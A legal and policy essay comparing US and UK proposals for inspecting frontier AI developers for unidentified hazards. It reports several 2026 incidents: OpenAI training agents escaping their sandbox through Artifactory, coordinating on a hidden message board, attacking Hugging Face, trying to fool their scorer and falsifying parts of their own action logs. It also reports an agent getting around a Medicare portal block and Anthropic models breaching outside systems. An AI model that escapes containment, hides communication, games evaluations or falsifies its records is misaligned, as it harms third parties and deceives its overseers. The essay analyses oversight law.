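The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also follow one of three routes:

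- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The third route is broad enough to cover many hazards that nobody has identified. If it is foreseeable that a model might evade control and cause mass casualties, an examiner need not know how it would do so. But the definition requires a single incident, which excludes damage that builds up over millions of conversations. The bill also does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a stock-market crash caused by trading models would probably not qualify, however large it was.

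A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a private, independent verification organization licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would assess the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months, even without an incident or suspicion. Smaller developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending would undergo only an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. A company that trained an unusually dangerous model on a modest budget could therefore avoid the fuller examination. The Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

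The verifier would be entitled to "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as access "at any time", but a court would apply the bill's wording, which leaves room to dispute how soon access must be given. The access would still be broad enough to cover interviews with engineers and old logs. The European Commission may struggle to obtain such logs when it evaluates a model.

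A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect it, so a judge would hear the developer's objection, but penalties could accumulate in the meantime. *Patel* suggests that this is a constitutional weakness. Using private verifiers would not avoid this problem, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

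Some provisions would encourage verifiers to look for new dangers. If a model's emergent capabilities made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. A verifier could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, even without an incident, to check earlier findings or monitor significant changes in risk.

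The government itself would have weaker powers. Officials could read the verifier's unredacted report and supporting material, but the bill does not let them test a model themselves. They would depend on a private examiner chosen by the developer, though they could revoke the examiner's licence.

### Emergency orders

If a verifier found a problem, it would recommend corrective action, and the developer would have to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to accept the recommendation, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

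The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk was too urgent. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. Breaking an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and breaking one wilfully could bring ten years in prison.

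Anthropic would have had much more protection under these rules than it had in June. The order would have had to describe the dangerous circumstances with reasonable particularity and state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have had to present adequate evidence at a hearing. But a developer could not normally ask a court to block a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for several weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence supported the order.

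The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would cover only restrictions made on that ground. If the Secretary sent another export-control letter and cited foreign military intelligence, the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. That could be difficult, especially if a letter gave no reason, as was the case with Lutnick's.

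Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would give auditors a reason to examine how a company uses its models internally, even if nobody had yet connected that use to one of the three routes. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

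### The other proposals

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would have the government inspect AI models. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after following the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

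The deadline protects developers from delays if the agency is slow or understaffed. It also makes it harder to do open-ended work, which takes longer than tests from a list. At the pace of GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network, the NSA could complete about 17 runs in sequence in 30 days, or more if it had the computers to run them in parallel. Because the trigger is release or deployment, the bill might never apply to a model that a company uses only to write its own code.

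Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill covers a much wider list of hazards. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Developers would have to hand over materials on request, and these could include code, training data and weights.

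| Bill | Hazards covered | Who inspects | Access | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, by three routes | Licensed private verifiers hired by the developer | Records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary | Size of the developer | Recommendations; emergency orders of up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable, for imminent risk |
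| American AI Security Act | Capabilities for serious cyber threats or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons | NSA | The model, and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | Planned release, or deployment after a substantial modification | Deployment generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Loss of control, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, scheming, and erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Department of Energy | May include code, training data and weights | Development of a model above 10²⁶ operations | No deployment without taking part; at least $1 million a day for violations; no pass mark |

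Anthropic's draft law has the narrowest remedies. It lists the risks it covers and allows restrictions only by court order. Rozenshtein notes that a few days before the Fable 5 letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, along with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring a court order provides some of that protection, but officials would need enough evidence to persuade a judge before they could impose any restriction.

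### Finding a danger outside the list

The engineer's note described a model that kept steering conversations in favour of one politician. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lawfully look for such behaviour, because a hidden aim is relevant to whether a model might evade its developer's control. The verifier could also read the note and question the engineer. If further tests showed that the model did nothing worse than influence voters, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order, because that is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The exclusivity rule would not apply either, so officials would have to look for another statute, much as the Commerce Department did in June.

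NSA analysts might also see the note, since they would receive information about safety tests. They could justify a search for hidden aims if such an aim might lead the model to attack computer systems. They could hardly justify a search for political bias, and recommending its removal would probably fall outside their authority. They could still tell the developer about the bias informally, and a developer that needed the NSA's approval would have a reason to listen.

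Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy could test for the bias directly, as a form of scheming or a threat to civil liberties, but it would have less power to act on what it found. A developer would have to take part in the programme to deploy a model, but the model would not have to meet any standard. Officials could report their findings to the developer and use them when advising Congress on permanent rules. The senators drafted the programme partly to gather evidence for a later law, so it makes sense that the bill lists a wide range of hazards but gives officials little power to act on them.

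Under Anthropic's draft, inspectors could use the note only if they connected it to a risk listed in the draft, and they would have to show that connection again to a judge to get an order.

None of the American proposals clearly authorises inspectors to look for, or to stop, a danger that falls outside these lists and has no obvious connection to anything on them. Inspectors could still come across such a danger while testing for something else, as UK AISI did in July.

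### What state officials may inspect

California's frontier AI law relies on developers' reports and does not create an inspectorate. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An older, more general California law lets the heads of state departments investigate business matters within their jurisdiction, inspect records and issue subpoenas that a court can enforce. The Attorney General could use these powers to check whether a developer followed its published safety framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but could search for unidentified hazards only as part of one of those checks. If a developer promised in its framework to investigate all unexpected behaviour, officials could ask for the records of those investigations.

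New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on incident reports and on frameworks that developers write themselves. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department has long experience of examining banks and insurers, but that experience does not give the new office the legal powers used in bank supervision. The state's Attorney General can subpoena records when investigating persistent fraud or illegality in business, but this requires more suspicion than advance inspection does. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists an Illinois statute, SB 315, as closely related to the California and New York laws.

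The July version of the FRONTIER Act could prevent states from going further. It would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, incident reporting or outside assessment. The part on assessment covers requirements to give anyone other than the developer access to a model, its weights, source code or test results for that purpose, so a state could not set up its own inspectorate for catastrophic risks. General subpoena laws like California's would survive, because the bill preserves laws that do not target AI developers. The effect on existing state laws on frontier AI is less clear. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at those laws, but a state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new".

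States and Congress have argued for more than a year over whether federal law should block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A discussion draft from House members in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze on some state laws. It would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill does not mention CAISI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) cites Trahan's section-by-section summary of 19 November, which says her new version would let more protective state laws stand. A state could probably then create its own inspection power.

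### Prospects in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, none of these bills had become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but this is well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes some openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Trump's opposition has already affected state legislation. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed"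 to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate.

### Britain

UK AISI can test models without a statute because British ministers can make agreements with developers, much as a private person can. They would need legal authority to compel a developer to allow testing. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the King's messengers broke into a writer's house and took his papers on a minister's warrant. The court held that this was a trespass because no law authorised such a warrant. Officials who logged in to an unreleased model without permission would face the same objection, and could also commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

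UK AISI has unusual freedom because it has no governing statute. It is not confined to a list of risks, so nobody could object that the attacks it discovered in July fell outside its legal purpose. Apart from the general law, its main limits are the terms that each developer accepts. But a developer can refuse access to a model or withhold its logs, and the institute can respond only by persuasion or publicity. It also could not order anyone to stop if it found something alarming.

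Other British regulators do have compulsory powers that reach AI companies. The data protection regulator can serve an assessment notice without suspecting a breach. The notice may require a company to admit officials, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it processes personal data. The company can appeal to a tribunal and, unless the notice is urgent, need not comply until the tribunal decides. Officials could use a notice to examine training data or records of customers' conversations, and might notice odd behaviour by a model. But they must be assessing compliance with data protection law, which has little to do with whether a model attacks computer networks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can make online services demonstrate how their algorithms work, but only to carry out its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023.

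The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 has the widest wording. Under section 14, the Health and Safety Executive can investigate any "situation or other matter whatsoever" if it thinks this necessary or expedient for the Act's general purposes. One purpose is to protect the public against risks to health or safety arising from the activities of people at work. Engineers training a model in London are people at work, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen is a risk to public health. On a literal reading, inspectors could therefore examine a frontier developer in Britain for a physical danger that nobody had yet identified.

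There seems to be no reported case of anyone trying this. A developer would argue that Parliament was thinking of factories, and that a crime committed by a future customer is too remote from the engineers' work. Because the Act's wording is general and Britain has no equivalent of the major-questions doctrine, this argument is weaker than it would be in the United States, but a court could still accept it. The Executive also lacks UK AISI's expertise, although section 14 lets it authorise another person to investigate and report. The Act would be of little use against a model trained in California, or against a danger to elections or bank accounts.

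The government's September 2026 update on its AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. If ministers introduce one, they could give UK AISI a right of access and leave its mandate as open as it is now. They would then have to state a purpose for that right, which a court could enforce under *Padfield*. The institute has never needed such a purpose while developers have given it access voluntarily.

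## Is inspection in advance better than investigation after an incident?

After an AI system has harmed somebody, officials can use powers that would have been little help beforehand. Those powers are older than any proposal to inspect frontier models and easier to defend in court, so a legislature might reasonably ask why it needs new ones. Three incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how long a dangerous behaviour can go unnoticed without inspection, and of whether an inspector would have found it sooner.

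### Powers that follow an incident

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can send a company a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and sworn testimony when it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice. Like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's demand in the college accreditation case, the demand must state the conduct under investigation and the applicable law, and only a court can enforce it.

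Incident-reporting duties cover only the events the law defines. California's duty mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer whose agent copied files from a stranger's server without hurting anyone would probably not have to report it.

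Legislative committees have the most freedom to ask questions. Since *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court has let committees of Congress compel testimony on any subject Congress could legislate on. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), it accepted that such inquiries sometimes lead up "blind alleys". A committee therefore doesn't need an incident to start an inquiry, although incidents often prompt one. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses too, but they have little power over an executive in California. Committees also cannot order a company to change a model.

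A demand for records is easier to defend after an incident because the incident establishes the demand's purpose and which records are relevant. Suppose an official asks for all records of one company's agents contacting one victim's servers during one week in July. The company knows what to produce, and a judge can tell whether a document is covered. The official does not have to explain why they chose this company rather than a rival. In Europe, the incident would also give the Commission reasonable grounds for suspicion, which it lacked for part of its inspection in *Nexans*. But such a narrow demand may miss the cause of the incident, which may lie months earlier, in records that have no obvious connection with the victim.

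### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack gives most of the following dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date when the new model's training started.

- **8 May:** An agent in training had a task that needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to break out through Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, and failed.
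- **12–13 May:** Other agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory.
- **26 May:** By now agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **11 June:** OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could use the same message board.
- **26–27 June:** Agents attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the exercises need not stop.
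- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Staff found the break-in, took the service offline and blocked the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents found another way out and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** They broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **20–21 July:** OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

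Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it detected the intrusion with its own AI tools and told law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. It learned that its own model was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. This was nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents had first reached the internet.

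Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research firm Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early accounts had described them as looking for the answers to their exercises. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, so an inspector who relies on logs could be misled.

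OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. The training runs in May, where the habit of leaving notes began, were outside the scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted in its report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also says it was aware while drafting that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, a concern that an investigator with statutory powers would not have.

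According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants a full investigation into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects this to take weeks or months. A regulator would need the records from May to answer the first question and would have to run new tests to answer the second.

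Advance inspection could plausibly have found this hazard. Evidence was available to an inspector who arrived between 26 May and 11 July and asked about recent alerts or odd network activity. Inspectors visiting every three months, on dates unrelated to these events, would have had about an even chance of arriving in that period. But OpenAI's own staff saw several of the signs and carried on, and OpenAI admits in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board, so an inspector would have had to judge the same evidence better than they did. One of the investigators describes her own surprise in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so it is unlikely that anyone would have written a test for this hazard beforehand.

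An inspector could have asked in June why the research environment had weaker monitoring than the product, without needing to foresee anything about message boards. OpenAI ran its most persistent model without the safeguards it uses for public products, and concluded afterwards that those safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary settings. A review limited to planned releases would have missed this model because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

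### The Medicare portal

On 18 June another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and spending. When the portal blocked a request, the agent worked around the block. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. Investigators have found no sign that it saw patients' records.

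Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on other outlets' reporting and OpenAI's own account, gives the later dates:

- **Mid-August:** OpenAI found the access while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face attack.
- **10 September:** It emailed a public Services Australia inbox.
- **11 September:** Staff at the agency read the email.
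- **15 September:** The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity.
- **22 September:** The agency first asked OpenAI for details.

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to find out why. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about 58 of the 84 days between the access and the email reporting it. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery would have brought that email forward by only about a week and a half. Services Australia then took 12 days to ask its first question, so a faster report would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

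An inspector with access to OpenAI's training logs could have found the breach in June or July. Because nobody can read every training run, the inspector would have needed software that searched for agents getting past access controls. Australia could not have sent that inspector to OpenAI's computers in the United States, so its officials depended on the company or on the regulator where the company is based.

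This case also provides the best argument for investigating after an incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack led it to search old records without looking for a particular victim. A regulator could do the same, but only if it had the power to look beyond the incident that triggered the investigation. A demand limited to the Hugging Face attack would not have covered the records that revealed the Medicare breach.

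### Anthropic's three breaches

The earliest of the three breaches by Anthropic's models happened in April. Anthropic found all three in its July review of old test runs and disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the first.

Advance inspection would very plausibly have worked here, since the evidence was in logs that Anthropic already had, but it would have depended on the method. If each breach took place in a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 of the roughly 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing a breach. It would have been far better to search all the logs automatically for connections to outside systems, or to check whether the test machines could reach the live internet. The internet check takes much less time and doesn't require any theory of what a model might do there.

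All three cases came to light because somebody looked. A reporting duty gives companies some incentive not to look, since the deadline usually runs from the day they become aware of an incident, and a company that never searches its logs stays unaware. Letting inspectors read the same logs weakens that incentive.

### A trigger that can miss the case behind it

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could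 order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after determining that such an incident had occurred.

In *AI already too powerful*, Lieu defends the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) by pointing to the export-control letter about Fable 5, and writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Under the text Lieu posted, a company subject to an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, and officials may inspect its premises to verify that it has obeyed. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. The company can also take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

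A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It must also involve one of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

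The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that another company's production servers are not a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would argue that the episode was a structured test that went wrong.

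The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, but only a small number of its staff used the research model that did most of the damage. On a strict reading, the Secretary could order OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

The Medicare breach fits no better. The testing exclusion might not apply, since training is arguably not testing, but nobody died and no one has reported large losses. The agent was also pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, finding health statistics, by means OpenAI had not intended. A court could read the definition of loss of control broadly enough to cover unintended means, though its wording refers to goals.

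The exclusion for testing is reasonable because developers should be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without fearing a shutdown order. The drafters could keep that protection but end it once a model affects somebody else's systems. The trigger would still be based on the last incident, however, and the next one might fall outside it for some other reason.

One clause would let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony "with respect to this section" even if no incident had occurred. Officials could use it in advance to check whether a company can shut its systems down, but they would find it hard to justify a general search for unknown hazards under a law about shutdowns.

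### Shavell's conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives the standard account of when to act before harm occurs. It compares safety rules, which apply beforehand, with liability, under which victims sue afterwards and the fear of paying damages makes companies careful. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

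Shavell favours liability where the company understands its own activity better than officials do. AI developers know more than regulators about how their models work and what precautions cost, which is a good reason not to let officials write detailed rules on training. But in all three cases the developer had the evidence and took weeks or months to understand it. Inspection also reduces the developer's advantage by giving the regulator some of its knowledge.

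Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face, but no company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start. A company faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether the damage is ten times its assets or a thousand times. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to guard against the worst harms.

Of these conditions, the 2026 evidence is clearest on the chance of escaping a lawsuit. A victim can sue only if it knows about the harm and who caused it. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and Services Australia and two of Anthropic's victims didn't know anything had happened.

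Criminal law may not apply if a developer did not intend its AI agents to enter other people's computers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988. A court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers, even if he had not intended the damage. OpenAI can argue that it intended its agents to stay where they were.

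Liability costs little until somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. With only a handful of frontier developers, the cost of inspection is small compared with the possible harm, though it would be a strong objection if there were thousands. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to investigate an unusually complicated incident.

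On balance, Shavell's conditions favour acting in advance against severe harms and harms that victims are unlikely to trace, and leaving ordinary, visible damage to the courts. But he assumes that regulators know which precautions to require, and they don't when the hazard is unidentified. His conditions therefore support advance inspection more firmly than they support any particular rule.

### The dispute over mandatory review

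*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory review. Sexton wants an independent body to decide before each release whether a frontier model is safe. The body could block the release, and would continue its oversight afterwards because of "unknown unknowns". He points out that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to make that decision before release. He would also raise CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to at least $100 million. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act takes a similar approach, with the NSA as reviewer.

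Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposes voluntary testing by CAISI instead. The paper calls the President's legal authority to require vetting doubtful, and argues that developers would take part to avoid a public backlash and perhaps stricter rules. The doubt is sound, but Congress could grant the authority by statute. The incentive to take part is also weakest for a model that a company never plans to release.

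The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to pre-approval altogether. It expects capture by industry, legal uncertainty and retaliation against companies a government dislikes, which it considers especially dangerous for a product that generates speech. Yet it considers the informal system behind the Fable 5 order worse in some ways than formal licensing, because nobody published a standard or a reason. It asks Congress for a regime limited to significant risks and subject to constitutional checks.

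Most of Cato's objections are to the power to withhold permission. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) divides an approval system into compulsory testing and a regulator's veto over what the company does next. Testing and audits can exist without the veto. The paper also explains that approval suits drugs because regulators can identify the product, mostly know what might go wrong, and can estimate how often it will. Frontier AI fits these assumptions poorly, which is a serious problem for an official who must declare a model safe, but much less so for one who only has to inspect it and report what is there.

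Inspection also exposes trade secrets to more people, takes up the time of scarce engineers and may give the public false confidence in a model that passed. A hostile government could inspect its critics repeatedly. These objections are reasons to limit who may inspect, how often and with what protection for secrets, and they would apply even if the inspector had no power to delay a release.

Removing the veto would also give AI developers less reason to cooperate with inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies test more, and behave better towards the regulator, because they will need its approval for their next product.

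## How could a statute leave the hazard open and still bind the inspector?

A legislature that wants inspectors to find new dangers must still limit their powers. It can list the risks they may look for, with or without a way to deal with unlisted ones. It can also state a purpose without specifying the risks, but then other parts of the statute have to limit the inspectors.

### Three ways to describe the hazard

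A closed list, such as the one in the American AI Security Act, gives the clearest limits. Developers would know what to prepare for, officials would know which specialists to hire, and a judge could tell whether a demand was relevant. But inspectors may have no right to see the record that matters, such as the engineer's note about a model that favoured one politician. Lists also go out of date quickly, and Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act four months after introducing it. The rulemaking section in the U.S. House text does not let the Under Secretary add a risk to the bill's definition, so an addition would probably need another Act of Congress.

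Legislators can end a list of hazards with a general category, such as "any other serious risk to public safety", which officials can use at once. But courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things like those before them. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fishing captain had told his crew to throw undersized fish overboard after an officer found them. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". The Supreme Court held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under that law, partly because the phrase followed "record" and "document". If "any other serious risk" followed a list of weapons, a court might similarly limit it to physical attacks. Drafters can make that reading less likely by adding "whether or not it resembles the risks above".

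*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a statute that would name five areas of risk: mass-casualty weapons and explosives, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. The engineer's note would probably fit under manipulation. The regulator could add areas as new threats emerged but could not summarily remove any. This would stop officials from narrowing the law without Congress, as two bank regulators proposed to do with the phrase "unsafe or unsound". However, the regulator could add an area only after somebody had noticed the danger, and noticing it is the inspectors' job. A list that mostly grows may also become the kind of checklist that, in Tarullo's account, discourages examiners from following up an odd observation.

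An open standard ties inspection to a purpose, such as detecting serious risks to public safety. It covers a new hazard as soon as somebody finds it, but developers cannot tell in advance what inspectors will ask for, and officials have more room for bias. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off in the duties that regulators impose on developers. Legislators can write a principle before anyone knows what good practice looks like, whereas a specific rule requires that knowledge and soon goes out of date. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, giving regulators investigative powers, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges. It assumes that officials can judge a company's precautions more easily than prescribe them, and that rich developers can cope with uncertainty. It notes that American nuclear regulation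 moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules towards principles.

The case for leaving the hazard open is stronger for an inspection power than for a duty. A developer that misreads a vague duty may pay a fine. If officials demand more than a vague inspection power permits, the developer can challenge the demand in court before handing anything over, provided the statute allows it. A legislature could therefore list the risks that every examination must cover and leave the rest open. It would have to reserve some of the inspectors' time for the open part, because the listed tests would probably take all of it otherwise.

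### Limits that can replace a named hazard

A statute can leave open what inspectors may look for and still restrict whom they may inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, instead of models above a computation threshold. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

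Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual computation threshold. It is also unclear what to count towards a threshold, for instance whether to include failed runs or the computation that produced the training data. Some hazards come from a combination of models, such as a highly capable agent working with a weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making a dangerous ability the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to test for it. A trigger based on a company's spending also helps inspectors, because they can check spending without first learning that a particular internal model exists.

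A company might split its spending among subsidiaries, though courts already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Other proposals set lower financial thresholds. ARI would cover a developer that has begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, applies to systems whose training would cost over $100 million at American cloud prices. These thresholds would cover some smaller companies, but they bring back the problem of measuring computation.

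If a statute states a public-safety purpose, a court can check each of the inspector's demands against it, as it can with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's duty to detect risks to consumers. The purpose limits the inspector better if the statute also sets a minimum level of harm, because otherwise "safety" might be read to cover an AI system's rude answers.

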